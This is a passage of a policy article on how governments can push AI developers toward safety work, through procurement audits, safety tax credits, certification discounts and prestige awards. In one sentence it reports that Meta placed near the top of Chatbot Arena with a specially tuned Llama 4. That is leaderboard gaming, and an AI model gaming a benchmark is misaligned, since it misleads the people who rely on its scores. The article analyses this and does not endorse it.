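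These penalties could be much heavier than those Pieces and Workado faced, but the evidence vendors supply is weak. They write it themselves, no outside assessor has to check it, and the memo doesn't set a maximum rate of wrong answers. Britain has considered building a free self-assessment tool into its purchasing rules, which would have the same weakness.

An earlier US memo, from April 2025, requires agencies to do some testing themselves. Before using "high-impact" AI, which strongly influences decisions about people's rights or safety, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. If twenty agencies buy the same chatbot, they could pay for much the same tests twenty times, when one published test would serve them all, as well as private buyers.

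Brundage and colleagues propose adding outside audit requirements to government contracts, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. Agencies already rely on independent assessors when they buy cloud computing, through a programme called FedRAMP. But governments don't always want more cautious products. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the company wanted to keep limits on military uses of its models and the government wanted fewer.

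### Paying developers to do safety work

Governments can also reward safety work directly. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for safety research, discounts for customers who choose certified systems, priority in federal purchasing, and a presidential medal. These rewards don't restrict anyone, so Arbel thinks they have a better chance of being adopted than mandates in the current political climate. They could also help develop the methods that later laws would require.

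Large developers have plenty of money, but a tax credit for safety work could still change which projects they assign engineers to. Arbel points out that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave it 1% to 2%. The precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases and led to hundreds of approved drugs. The act also gave successful companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the tax credit can't account for all of those approvals.

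The main difficulty with subsidies is paying only for work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Suppose a developer already plans to spend $100 million on safety, and a 20% credit persuades it to spend $110 million. The government pays $22 million for $10 million of extra work. If the credit covers only spending above last year's $100 million, the same extra work costs the government $2 million. But if the developer had planned to raise its budget to $108 million anyway, the government pays that $2 million for only $2 million of extra work.

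Developers could also relabel ordinary research as safety research. Arbel acknowledges this risk but argues that companies already have strong reasons to invest in making models more capable, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would make little sense and could damage their reputations. However, a company could relabel work it was already doing without diverting any money. The line between safety research and capability research is blurred enough to make this easy, since some safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal include audits in their design for this reason, so the credit would need competent auditors to work well.

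Discounts for customers of certified AI vendors also depend on measurement. Arbel compares them to tax breaks for efficient appliances, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign products for the American market. A 10% credit on AI services would be a strong incentive, because a certified vendor with $50 million in eligible sales could charge up to $5.6 million more without raising its customers' net costs. But nobody can test some of the properties Arbel wants to certify, such as resistance to deceptive behaviour, as reliably as a laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use.

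The evidence that prestige improves safety is weaker than it looks. Arbel notes that workplaces in a US government recognition scheme have injury rates about 50% below their industry average, but a below-average rate is generally a condition of joining. A study found that the benefits of the Baldrige quality award exceeded its costs by 820 to 1, but NIST, which runs the award, commissioned the study. Arbel also argues that a company can't consistently fake its way to the top of a public leaderboard, but Meta got close to the top of Chatbot Arena with a specially tuned version of Llama 4.

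Governments could reduce these problems by paying for work that other people can use. If a developer publishes a test method, a data set or a safety tool, officials can see what they paid for, and other companies benefit even if the developer had planned the work anyway. Arbel's medal would require winners to publish some of their safety practices or tools, and a tax credit could have the same condition.
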